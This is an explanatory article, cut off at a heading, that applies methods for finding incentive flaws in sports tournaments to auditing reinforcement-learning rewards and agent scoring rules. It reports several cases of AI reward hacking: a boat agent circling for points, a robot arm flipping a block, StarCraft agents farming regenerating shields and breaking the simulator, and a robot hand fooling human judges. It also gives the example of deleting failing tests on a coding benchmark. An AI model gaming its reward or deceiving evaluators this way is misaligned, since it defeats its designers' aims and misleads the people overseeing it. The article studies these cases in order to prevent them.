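# Auditing reward functions and agent scoring with the methods used to find incentive flaws in sports tournaments

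## When the rules pay for losing: tournaments and reward functions compared

A tournament rule is the full set of provisions that turns match results into rankings, places and prizes, including the points for a win, the tie-breaks, who advances and who meets whom next. Organisers write these provisions so that teams will try to win, but sometimes they combine in a way that makes a team better off losing, drawing or scoring against itself. Economists and operations researchers have developed methods to find such flaws before play starts, measure them and repair them. People who train and test AI systems have a similar problem. They write a formula to score a program's behaviour, and the program sometimes gets a high score by doing something nobody wanted. Whether an auditor can use the sports methods on those formulas depends on how closely the two kinds of rule correspond.

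### Barbados against Grenada, 1994

On 27 January 1994, Barbados played Grenada in the last match of a three-team qualifying group for the Caribbean Cup, a regional football tournament. Only the group winner would advance. According to RSSSF's *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*, a match record kept by football statisticians, Puerto Rico had already beaten Barbados and lost to Grenada. Grenada had three points and a goal difference of +2, Puerto Rico had three points and −1, and Barbados had no points and −1. If Barbados won, all three teams would have three points, and goal difference would decide the group. A one-goal win would leave Barbados on 0 and Grenada on +1, so Barbados needed to win by two.

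The organisers had also decided that a match level after 90 minutes would go into up to 30 minutes of extra time. The first goal in extra time ended the match and counted as two.

*When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016) describes what followed. Barbados led 2–0, the margin it needed, until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. Barbados attacked for a few minutes without success, and in the 87th minute a Barbadian defender deliberately put the ball into his own net to make it 2–2. The Grenadian players worked out why and tried to score in either goal, while the Barbadians split up to defend both. The score stayed 2–2 until Barbados scored in the 94th minute to win 4–2.

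| Score after 90 minutes (Barbados first) | Final goal difference, Barbados / Grenada | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | +1 / 0 | Barbados |
| 2–1 | 0 / +1 | Grenada |
| 2–2, then a Barbadian goal in extra time | +1 / 0 | Barbados |
| 2–2, then a Grenadian goal in extra time | −3 / +4 | Grenada |
| 3–2 | 0 / +1 | Grenada |
| 2–3 | −2 / +3 | Grenada |

At 2–1, Barbados could reach a two-goal margin by scoring a third goal in normal time, or by scoring an own goal and then the first goal of extra time. For a rough comparison, suppose each side scores at a steady rate of 1.5 goals per 90 minutes. Barbados would then have about a 5 percent chance of scoring again in the last three minutes of normal time, and about a 32 percent chance of scoring first in thirty minutes of extra time. On those figures, the own goal was the better move if Barbados had more than about a 15 percent chance of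 holding 2–2 until the whistle. It also made sense to score the own goal late, because that left Grenada less time to break the tie by scoring in either goal.

Grenada's response follows from the same table. A goal in Barbados's net would have made the score 2–3 and an own goal would have made it 3–2, and Grenada would have qualified either way. If the score stayed at 2–2, Grenada risked elimination in extra time.

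Part of this argument doesn't depend on scoring rates. If normal time ends at 2–1, Barbados is out. If it ends at 2–2, Barbados goes through if it scores next and is out otherwise. So ending normal time with the worse score never hurts Barbados's chance of going through and sometimes helps it. The same is true for Grenada of losing 3–2 instead of drawing 2–2. An auditor of a tournament rule looks for pairs of results like these, in which the worse result does at least as well whatever happens next, and sometimes better.

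FIFA, football's world governing body, did not punish Barbados, and the organisers dropped the provision after the tournament. It had applied in five matches and caused trouble in one. Kendall and Lenten think that testing some scenarios beforehand, perhaps with simulations, might have exposed the problem, and that close matches were the obvious ones to try. They admit that this is easy to say afterwards. *Winning by Losing* (Dagaev and Sonin, 2013) explains that organisers miss such cases because the game-theoretic analysis is cumbersome and the situation in which a team benefits from losing may be very unlikely to arise.

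### Three kinds of profitable losing

Manipulation means gaining a better outcome under the rule by deliberately producing a worse result. Tanking is a narrower term for a team deliberately losing a match or dropping points for a later or indirect gain. Collusion means that two or more participants arrange a result that serves them jointly at the expense of others or of the designer's aim. *When neither team wants to win* (Csató, 2018) points out that tanking can become collusion when a draw is the best result for both sides of a match.

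A rule is incentive compatible, or strategy-proof, if no participant can ever gain by performing worse. A rule or a component of one is monotone if a better result never lowers the participant's outcome. For a single team deciding whether to win its match, *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (2024) gives the intuition that nobody can improve her chances by deliberately losing. Monotone components do not guarantee a monotone whole. In the Caribbean group, a goal always improved a team's goal difference, and a better goal difference never lowered its position in the table. The incentive flaw came from combining that table with the extra-time provision. The discard rule, a component that leaves some results out of the count, will need particular attention later. In the European qualifiers for the 2014 World Cup, for example,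 the comparison of second-placed teams ignored their matches against sixth-placed teams.

Kendall and Lenten surveyed rules with unintended effects across many sports, and not all of their cases resemble the Caribbean one. In a 1979 cricket cup, Somerset needed only to avoid a heavy defeat to reach the quarter-finals, so its captain ended the innings after one over with a single run on the board. Worcestershire won in ten balls. The captain had checked the laws with the governing board beforehand, but the board's disciplinary committee still voted 17 to 1 to expel Somerset. At the 2012 Olympics, the British cyclist Philip Hindes said he had crashed on purpose after a bad start because a fall earned a restart, though his team later called this a misunderstanding. The survey also shows how one rule change can lead to another. Kendall and Lenten believe that a 2006 change to restarts in Australian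 football gave defenders more reason to concede a single point on purpose. The league restricted the practice in 2009.

They argue that these flaws arise because administrators want entertainment, profit and the growth of the sport, while athletes mostly want to win, and because new rules are hard to test in practice. Even a trial would be unlikely to reveal every case where a rule goes wrong.

In *On the design of multi-stage tournaments when some results are carried over*, Csató (2019) uses the survey's examples to identify three situations in which a team might prefer to lose: losing may give it an advantage next season, give it a more convenient opponent later in the same tournament, or leave it strictly better off because of the tournament's design. Dagaev and Sonin had already drawn much the same distinctions. They also mention bribery but set it aside because the rules do not create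 it.

Losing can help a team in a later season mainly through player drafts such as the NBA's, which give weaker teams better odds of an early pick. Organisers do this to even out the competition. An auditor can measure how much this reduces effort, but whether the reduction is acceptable is a policy question.

In the women's badminton doubles at the 2012 London Olympics, pairs tried to lose because they could expect a more favourable opponent if they did. A group stage was followed by a knockout with a fixed bracket. When China's Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang met South Korea's Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na in the last match of Group A, both pairs had already qualified, and the match would decide only which of them finished first. Another Chinese pair had just finished second in Group D. According to Kendall and Lenten, the winner of Group A would join that pair's half of the draw, while the runner-up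 could not meet it before the final. Both sides then tried to lose. In the evening's other match, in Group C, a second South Korean pair tried to lose to Indonesia to upset the plan, and the Indonesians tried to lose too.

The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs the next morning. BWF's *London 2012* (2012) lists the charges as "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and conduct abusive or detrimental to the sport. The federation rejected South Korea's appeal, and Indonesia withdrew its own, according to BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012). In NDTV's *London Games shine light on badminton intrigue*, the former Olympic silver medallist Gail Emms recalls that many people had already pointed out how the rules could be bent.

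Similar situations keep coming up. In 1998, an Indonesian defender deliberately scored an own goal against Thailand when the group winner was due to play the hosts, Vietnam, in the semi-final. FIFA fined both teams. Before Austria met Algeria at the World Cup in June 2026, BroBible's *Why Austria And Algeria Could Throw Final Group J Match* (2026) argued that the loser might be better off.

In all of these cases, the gain depends on a forecast. The Chinese pair did better by finishing second only if that put them in the half of the draw with more convenient opponents, and even a weaker opponent can win on the day. To show that the incentive exists, an auditor needs a measure of playing strength and an assumption about what the players want, such as keeping two pairs from the same country apart.

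Showing that a team is strictly better off within the rules requires neither. The auditor takes the text of the rule, holds all the other results fixed, changes one result for the worse and checks who qualifies. If the team's outcome improves in even one case, the rule is not incentive compatible, whatever the team's form or motives. This makes it the most clear-cut of the three to audit. Csató also considers it the most serious, because the team "certainly benefits from a weaker performance". That slightly overstates what happened in the Caribbean match, where the own goal gave Barbados only a chance of qualifying. The description fits Grenada's attempted own goal better, since a 3–2 defeat guaranteed qualification.

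There is also a practical reason to examine the rules instead of the players. Csató (2022), in *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments*, observes that tanking is almost impossible to prove and that a suspected team cannot show that it played honestly. Sanctions have also been inconsistent. FIFA let Barbados advance, while Somerset was expelled, though neither had broken the laws of its game.

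### Rewards, policies and a boat that would not finish

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game, and a reward function, which is a formula or separate program, gives it a number for what it did. Training then adjusts the program so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The result is a policy, meaning what the trained program does in each situation.

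Evaluators use a related tool, a scoring rule, to turn a finished agent's attempts at evaluation tasks into a score or rank. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. Reward hacking means getting a high reward or score through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the task, and it can occur under either a reward function or a scoring rule.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player is meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit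 other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report in *Specification gaming* that they had collected around 60 such cases. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which did find a way to earn a high reward. FIFA took a similar view of Barbados, as a team making the best of the rules it had.

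### The correspondence, term by term

| In a tournament | In reinforcement learning or agent evaluation |
|---|---|
| Organiser | Reward designer or evaluator |
| Tournament rule | Reward function or scoring rule, with the environment's own rules |
| Team | Policy |
| Match result | What the policy did in one attempt |
| Place or prize | Reward, score or rank |
| Manipulation | Reward hacking |
| Incentive compatibility | Hacking does not pay |

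Garrido-Merchán (2026) states the last line formally in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, which sets out a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a single agent choosing actions step by step for reward.) The dictionary pairs "incentive compatibility" with "Reward hacking does not pay", with the explanation that honest or intended behaviour is optimal.

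The entry's argument relies on mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired behaviour and looks for rules that will produce it. A designer commits to a reward function, and the agent's optimal policy is its best response. Choosing a reward that makes the desired behaviour the best response is therefore a mechanism design problem with one participant. Garrido-Merchán calls this correspondence exact and concludes that whatever mechanism design has established about the limits of rules also applies to reward engineering. On this reading, the circling boat did not malfunction. Garrido-Merchán compares reward hacking to a contractor making the most of a badly written contract.

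The standard example of an incentive-compatible rule is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 7. Bidding 10 or 12 wins the item for 7, and bidding 5 loses it. If the item is worth only 5, bidding 8 wins it at a loss of 2. Bidding the true value is never worse than any other bid, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do.

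The exactness has limits for an auditor. It applies to the optimal policy, and training may stop well short of the optimum, so a reward function can have a flaw that does not show in the behaviour of the system trained on it. It also applies only to a single agent. When a scoring rule ranks several agents against one another, each agent's outcome depends on the others, as in a tournament. The designer then has to reason about equilibria, which are combinations of behaviour in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. The formal definition in mechanism design also concerns truthful reports. A bidder states a value, and the rule is sound if lying does not help. In sport, the equivalent of lying is playing badly, and applying the idea to a policy requires someone to define what playing badly would be.

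### Two differences that affect every step

Teams find loopholes by reasoning about the rules. The Barbadian players knew the rule, saw the clock and changed their plan, and the Grenadians worked it out a few moments later. Players may also miss a loophole, or see it and hold back out of pride or fear of disqualification. Training works by selection and reinforces any behaviour that scores well, however strange or humiliating. The boat agent didn't need to understand the race or the scoring, because circling earned points and training therefore made it more frequent. The practical question for a reward function is whether training could run into the loophole, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. The contrast with teams is less sharp for agents built on language models, which can read a description of the scoring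 and reason about it much as a team does. An auditor of such agents has to allow for loopholes found through either reasoning or selection.

The other difference is that in sport everyone agrees that a defeat is worse than a win and that conceding a goal is worse than not conceding one. In the badminton case, some people argued that the pairs were doing their best to win the tournament, but nobody disputed that winning the match was the better result. This shared ranking lets an analyst say that the rules rewarded a worse result. A reward function has no such ranking apart from the reward itself, and by that measure circling the lagoon was better than finishing the race.

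So the designer has to supply the ordering separately. The order of worse behaviour is the auditor's written list of pairs of behaviours in which one is plainly worse than the other for the task's purpose. For the boat, circling in a lagoon would be worse than completing the course, and for the robot arm, flipping the block would be worse than stacking it. The list only needs to include pairs whose ranking nobody who understands the task would dispute. With this list, an auditor can test whether an agent can gain by hacking, much as they would test whether a competitor can gain by losing.

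The audit then runs in this order:

1. Write the order of worse behaviour and state what must never pay.
2. Check the structure of the rule against known theorems.
3. Search for a case in which the worse behaviour pays.
4. Measure how often the flaw pays, and how much.
5. Look for flaws that need two participants.
6. Look for deliberate underperformance in the record of play.
7. Repair the rule and test the repair.

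## Stating what must never pay

An audit of a tournament starts with a written property that the tournament's rules either have or lack. "Teams should always want to win" is too loose because it doesn't specify what a team stands to gain or what counts as playing worse. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (Csató, 2020) gives a version precise enough to check by hand or by computer for tournaments in which teams play in groups and the best advance to a later event.

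### The definition for a group tournament

Every team finishes with an allocation: 2 if it has qualified, 1 if it goes into a play-off and 0 if it is out. Let V be the complete set of results and R(V, x) the allocation of team x under those results. Let V′ be a second set of results, identical to V except that x has conceded more goals. Team x can manipulate the system if, for some V and V′,

R(V, x) < R(V′, x).

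The system is strategy-proof if no team can do this under any set of results.

Code that implements "identical except" should hold fixed x's own goals and all the matches between other teams. Csató's printed inequalities keep the other groups fixed and require x to concede at least as many goals to each opponent as before, but they don't fix the goals that x scores. A literal implementation would therefore wrongly flag a team that scored more and qualified on merit. Csató's summary in words describes a team letting an opponent score more, so the inequalities are clearly meant to cover only changes in the goals x concedes.

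The definition counts one set of results as worse than another only if it is the same set with extra goals conceded. Applying it therefore doesn't require judging whether a narrow win over a strong team is a better performance than a big win over a weak one.

### Why monotone parts are not enough

A group ranking is monotone, in Csató's definition, if a team with more points always finishes above a team with fewer. In the Caribbean group, a sound table failed because of the extra-time rule added to it. The European qualifiers for the 2018 World Cup used only monotone rankings and could still reward a worse result. The winners of the nine six-team groups qualified, and the eight best runners-up went into play-offs. The organisers also ranked the runners-up by points but, as in the 2014 qualifiers, excluded matches against the sixth-placed team. Both rankings were monotone, and a higher place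 in either never brought a worse allocation.

Csató took the real results with two rounds left and invented results for the remaining matches in Bulgaria's group. Bulgaria's last match was away to Luxembourg.

| | Bulgaria wins 1–0 | Bulgaria draws 1–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria in its group | 2nd, 18 points | 2nd, 16 points |
| Bottom team in the group | Luxembourg | Belarus |
| Bulgaria's points against the bottom team (ignored) | 6 | 3 |
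| Points that count among the runners-up | 12 | 13 |
| Place among the nine runners-up | 9th | 5th |
| Allocation | 0 | 1 |

Bulgaria would lift Luxembourg off the bottom by conceding an equaliser. The organisers would then ignore Bulgaria's matches against Belarus, in which it had earned three points, and count those against Luxembourg, in which it had earned four. A monotone ranking rewards better results as long as the same matches are counted, but Bulgaria could change which matches counted. Csató's theorems identify which group systems have this weakness, and they belong to the next step of the audit.

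Some of the invented results are far-fetched (Belarus beats the Netherlands 7–0). Their implausibility doesn't affect whether the rule is strategy-proof, but it matters a great deal when an auditor later asks how often exploiting the flaw would help.

### The same property for a reward function

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a set of results is a trajectory, the step-by-step record of the situations an agent met and the actions it took in one attempt. The counterpart of the allocation is the return, which is the total reward along the trajectory. The order of worse behaviour then becomes a list of pairs of trajectories. If G is the return, the property to test is

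G(worse) ≤ G(better) for every pair on the list.

Both trajectories in a pair should start from the same position, and chance events should have the same outcomes in both where possible. This serves the same purpose as holding the other results fixed in a tournament. The inequality allows ties, as Csató's does. The audit should still note them, because a reward that scores two behaviours equally does not steer training away from the worse one.

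For an agent evaluation, the auditor compares pairs of runs by score instead of return. For a coding benchmark, the auditor might write that deleting a failing test is worse than leaving it and reporting the failure. The scoring rule fails if the run with the deletion ever scores higher.

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal without crashing. The designer gives +1 for the goal, −1 for a crash and −0.1 for every step, with no discounting, so a reward counts the same whether it comes early or late. These terms can favor crashing when combined, even though each looks sensible on its own. If the agent starts 30 steps from the goal and next to an obstacle, reaching the goal returns 1 − 3.0 = −2.0. Crashing on the first step returns −1 − 0.1 = −1.1, which makes crashing at once the best available policy.

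Reaching the goal in n steps returns 1 − 0.1n, which equals the crash's return of −1.1 when n is 21, so crashing returns more on any longer path. In general, crashing returns more whenever it saves more than 20 steps, because 20 steps subtract the 2 points that separate the goal from a crash. Doubling the crash penalty to −2 only moves the break-even point to 31 steps.

A short order of worse behaviour for this task, with a time limit of 100 steps, gives these results:

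| Worse | Better | Returns (worse / better) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 40 steps | Reach it in 30 | −3.0 / −2.0 | Pass |
| Crash on step 29 | Reach the goal in 30 | −3.9 / −2.0 | Pass |
| Crash on step 1 | Reach the goal in 30 | −1.1 / −2.0 | Fail |
| Crash on step 1 | Stand still until time runs out | −1.1 / −10.0 | Fail |

A designer who checked only the late crash would have approved this reward. As with Bulgaria's draw, the flaw comes from how the parts combine and appears only in some cases.

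Researchers have seen trained agents behave this way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared agents that learned from demonstrations with rewards that were always positive, always negative or neutral. In a task with several ways for an episode to end, negative rewards led to shorter episodes and a lower success rate than neutral ones, because agents ended the episode without doing the task. With positive rewards, agents prolonged episodes until the time limit in every environment. *DERAIL* (2020) isolates the problem in a three-state test environment where the agent can either move back and forth between two states or leave. If every step earns −1, the agent should leave at once, and if every step earns +1, it should stay. A learning algorithm biased towards leaving will therefore appear to work very well in the first version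 and very badly in the second.

### Sanity checks on driving rewards

The best-known attempt to test published rewards like this came from Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They also proposed eight sanity checks. Four of these can show that a reward is faulty:

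- It contains unsafe shaping, which means extra reward for behaviour the designer thinks will help.
- It ranks two trajectories in the opposite order from human consensus.
- It tolerates more risk than people would.
- It has a loophole that a trained policy has learned to use.

The remaining four are warnings: missing attributes, redundant attributes, design by trial and error, and an incomplete published description of the problem.

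The ranking check uses an order of worse behaviour that contains only one pair. In one trajectory, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Knox and colleagues assumed that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions were described in enough detail to calculate both returns, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

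The two that passed had problems with risk. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen with a toy driving example. A completed trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50, which is the right order. But a car that completes 90 percent of its trips and crashes on the other 10 percent averages 9 − 5 = 4, which beats staying parked. Driving breaks even with staying parked when one trip in six ends in a crash, since five completed trips at 10 cancel one crash at −50.

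Knox and colleagues worked out this break-even point for all nine rewards and converted it into kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would have scored better by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is not a goal. A ranking of which behaviour is worse therefore needs to compare some pairs of gambles, such as "crashes on one trip in a thousand" against "stays parked", as well as pairs of single trajectories.

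Knox and colleagues argue that the reward defines the task and should not depend on how good the current driver is. They accept that with a large crash penalty, an unskilled learner's best option can be never to move, so it never improves. Rather than lower the penalty for good, they would start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

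Their loophole check comes closest to Csató's definition. They take an observed trajectory that contains bad behaviour, edit it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and estimate the returns of both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. The edit is harder to make than in football, where changing 1–0 to 1–1 leaves every other result unchanged. If a car brakes earlier, the traffic around it responds, and the auditor has to estimate how.

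*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It also judged it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour, because driving is so complex.

### Measuring agreement with human rankings

More recent work puts a number on how far a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. Muslimani and colleagues call theirs the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or just some pairs of them, and the reward's returns rank the same pairs. If P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the coefficient is

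(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts pairs tied only under the reward and Y counts pairs tied only in the human ranking. It runs from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1. Nobody needs to know the "true" reward, which earlier distance measures between rewards required.

The toy driving example has four things to rank: the completed trip, the parked car, the crash and the 90/10 gamble. They form six pairs. The reward orders five of these pairs as a cautious human would and differs on whether the gamble beats staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

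Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid-world task. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 percent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own performance measure, which is less noisy than any real expert's judgement would be.

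Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match the preferences of a person who had judged 148 pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20 percent when the practitioner had not. The groups had six and five members and the standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The comparison group still saw the returns for every pair of clips, which suggests that adding up the disagreements between returns and preferences helps. The team also used a smoothed version of the coefficient as a training objective, so that a program can learn a reward directly from ranked pairs.

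The coefficient has a drawback for this step of the audit because it averages over all pairs and weights them equally. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it to compare learned rewards with the built-in rewards of three simulated robot tasks. The best method on each task scored 0.72, 0.88 and 0.63. If ties were rare, the learned reward reversed roughly 14, 6 and 18 percent of pairs. In the driving example, 0.67 looks respectable, but the one reversed pair concerns risking a collision. An auditor who has listed what must never pay should require Q to be zero on that list, and can then report the coefficient on a wider sample to measure general quality.

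The sample has to be varied, because trajectories from one part of the task can't reveal a fault in another. Muslimani and colleagues generated theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In their four-by-four grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200, but a driving simulator may well need many more trajectories.

### Why the list has to be limited

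It would be better still to require that the reward never disagree with the designer's true aim about anything. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied what that would take. They compare two reward functions, one standing for the true aim and the other for the proxy that the designer wrote down. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

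J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, so a policy change that increases the proxy reward can never decrease the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. It then scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer the other two, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another by the proxy and lower by the owner's measure.

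That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic every day, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, averaging 1 against 0.9, even though it is worth less to the owner, at 1 against 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy identically. Both cases are trivial, because a constant reward gives an agent nothing to learn from, and a reward with an identical ranking differs from the true reward only in scale.

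The idea is easiest to see when an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between policies and then commit to the result. Suppose both rewards agree on which policy is best and which is worst. Under each reward, any other policy is exactly as good as some mixture of those two. Suppose one such policy matches a 60 percent chance of the best policy under the first reward and a 40 percent chance under the second. Then a 50 percent mixture is worse than that policy by the first reward and better by the second, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture under both rewards, which makes the rankings identical. The full theorem extends the result to policies that randomize separately in each situation. It still holds when restricted to policies close to the best by the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

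So no auditor can certify that a simplified reward agrees with the designer's true aim across all possible behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs an extra condition. The condition is that the policies must not all lie on one line when each is plotted as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation.

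A limited order of worse behaviour demands less than unhackability, so an auditor can test it. It covers only a chosen set of comparisons. The sports definition is limited in the same way. Strategy-proofness requires only that conceding more goals never helps, not that a tournament ranks teams by their true quality, which would be hopeless. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a milder definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts a reasonable proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse by the true reward than some reference policy. The reward in the crash example is hackable even by this definition, given a reference policy that drives to the goal.

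Some lists are impossible to satisfy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some orderings of trajectories can't be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, a delivery robot might be required to visit the clean ward before the infectious one, setting out each time from the same corridor. If its record of the situation doesn't include where it has already been, both orders consist of the same steps, and without discounting they earn the same total. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a related case in which two policies differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches, so no reward can separate them. Abel and colleagues also supply efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. It makes sense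 to run such a check on the list first, because failing an impossible test doesn't reveal a flaw in the reward.

### Failures nobody has imagined

One objection is that an auditor can list only the failures someone has already thought of, and reward hacking is known for producing others. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. In one, researchers trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields regenerate, so the agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a new objective should not be trusted even after extensive testing.

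The objection is correct that a clean result on the list is evidence only about the pairs it contains. But the sports definition of manipulation covers cases nobody foresaw. Csató didn't have to foresee Luxembourg overtaking Belarus, because "concedes more goals, all else equal" is a relation that applies to every match in every possible table.

An auditor of rewards can write relations too. For example, an auditor could state that a trajectory that returns to an earlier situation without having advanced the task is worse than the same trajectory with that detour cut out. This covers the boat circling in its lagoon and the regenerating shields, even if the auditor had thought of neither. The auditor does need to define "situation" carefully. Dharna and colleagues also describe an agent playing *Pokémon Red* that earned reward for seeing new screens and stopped to watch animated flowers and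 water. Its screens kept changing, so the relation would miss this behavior if situations were compared pixel by pixel, but would catch it if they were defined by the agent's place in the game, since the agent was idling in the starting town.

People can also recognise failures they would not have predicted, which is a good reason to sample trajectories from trained agents, as Muslimani and colleagues did, and to have someone rank them. Any new kind of bad behaviour then goes on the list as another pair or, better, another relation.

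People can also fail to recognise which behaviour is worse. In another case that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp. The judges preferred the fake, so any ranking of behaviour based on their judgements would have put that pair in the wrong order. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that let the judges see depth.

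## Checking the structure of a rule against known theorems

Once the property is written down, an auditor can often learn a lot about whether a rule satisfies it just by reading the rule. Researchers have proved that some structures always allow situations in which a competitor gains by losing, and that others never do. If a rule has one of these structures, the auditor can reject or clear it without simulating any play.

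### A vacant place

Dagaev and Sonin begin with four teams, A, B, C and D, that play two round-robin tournaments, in which every team plays every other. The winner of each tournament qualifies for the Champions League, European football's leading club competition. If one team wins both, the runner-up in Tournament 1 takes the vacant place.

A win is worth three points and a draw one. Suppose that in Tournament 1, A won all its matches, B beat C and D, and C beat D. In Tournament 2, A has beaten C and drawn with D, C has beaten B and D, and D has beaten B. Only the match between A and B remains, and B can no longer finish first.

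| Team | Tournament 1, final points | Tournament 2, one match to go | Tournament 2 if B loses | Tournament 2 if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qualify | | | A and B | A and C |

If B loses, A wins both tournaments and B gets the vacant place. If B wins or draws, C finishes first in Tournament 2, so no place falls vacant and B is eliminated. After a draw, C would finish one point ahead of A.

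The example doesn't depend on the points system. If B loses, A and C both have two wins in Tournament 2, but A has a draw where C has a defeat, so any sensible table puts A first. If B wins, A and C have each lost once, but C has two wins to A's one, so C comes first.

The general theorem covers two or more round-robin tournaments with the same teams, each offering at least one place in an international competition. There must be at least four teams, and more teams than places. Under these conditions, there is always a set of results in which some team qualifies if it loses a match but not if it wins, whatever monotone ranking each tournament uses and however the organiser reallocates vacant places.

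The proof constructs a case in which a team gains by losing, whatever rule the organiser chooses. A single vacant place has to go to one of the tournaments, labelled Tournament 1 here. Team X finishes just outside the qualifying places in Tournament 1 and is bottom of Tournament 2. Team Y holds the last qualifying place in both. If X loses to Y, Y qualifies twice and X gets the vacant place. The other results can be arranged so that a win for X drops Y below a third team, Z. Z then takes the place in Tournament 2, and X does not qualify. In the four-team example, B is X, A is Y and C is Z.

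An organiser therefore can't fix the problem by finding a better way to pass on vacant places. In the published version of the paper, Dagaev and Sonin call such systems "generically incentive incompatible".

No team can gain by losing a match in a single round-robin with a monotone ranking or in a knockout cup. When a league and a cup are combined, whether a team can gain by losing depends on the rules. Dagaev and Sonin consider two international competitions and a cup winner who may already have qualified for either of them through the league. The organiser can give the vacant place to the next team in the league or to the losing cup finalist, and this choice can depend on which competition the cup winner had already qualified for, so there are four possible rules. Only the rule that always gives the place to the next team in the league ensures that no team can gain by losing.

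This "safe" verdict holds only for the property the auditor wrote down, which keeps all other results fixed and doesn't subtract effort from a player's payoff. Krumer, Megidish and Sela study a round-robin with four equal players and two identical prizes, in which effort reduces a player's payoff whether they win or lose. They find that after some first-round results, a player can raise their expected payoff by losing in the second round.

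### Lokomotiv against Spartak, 2012

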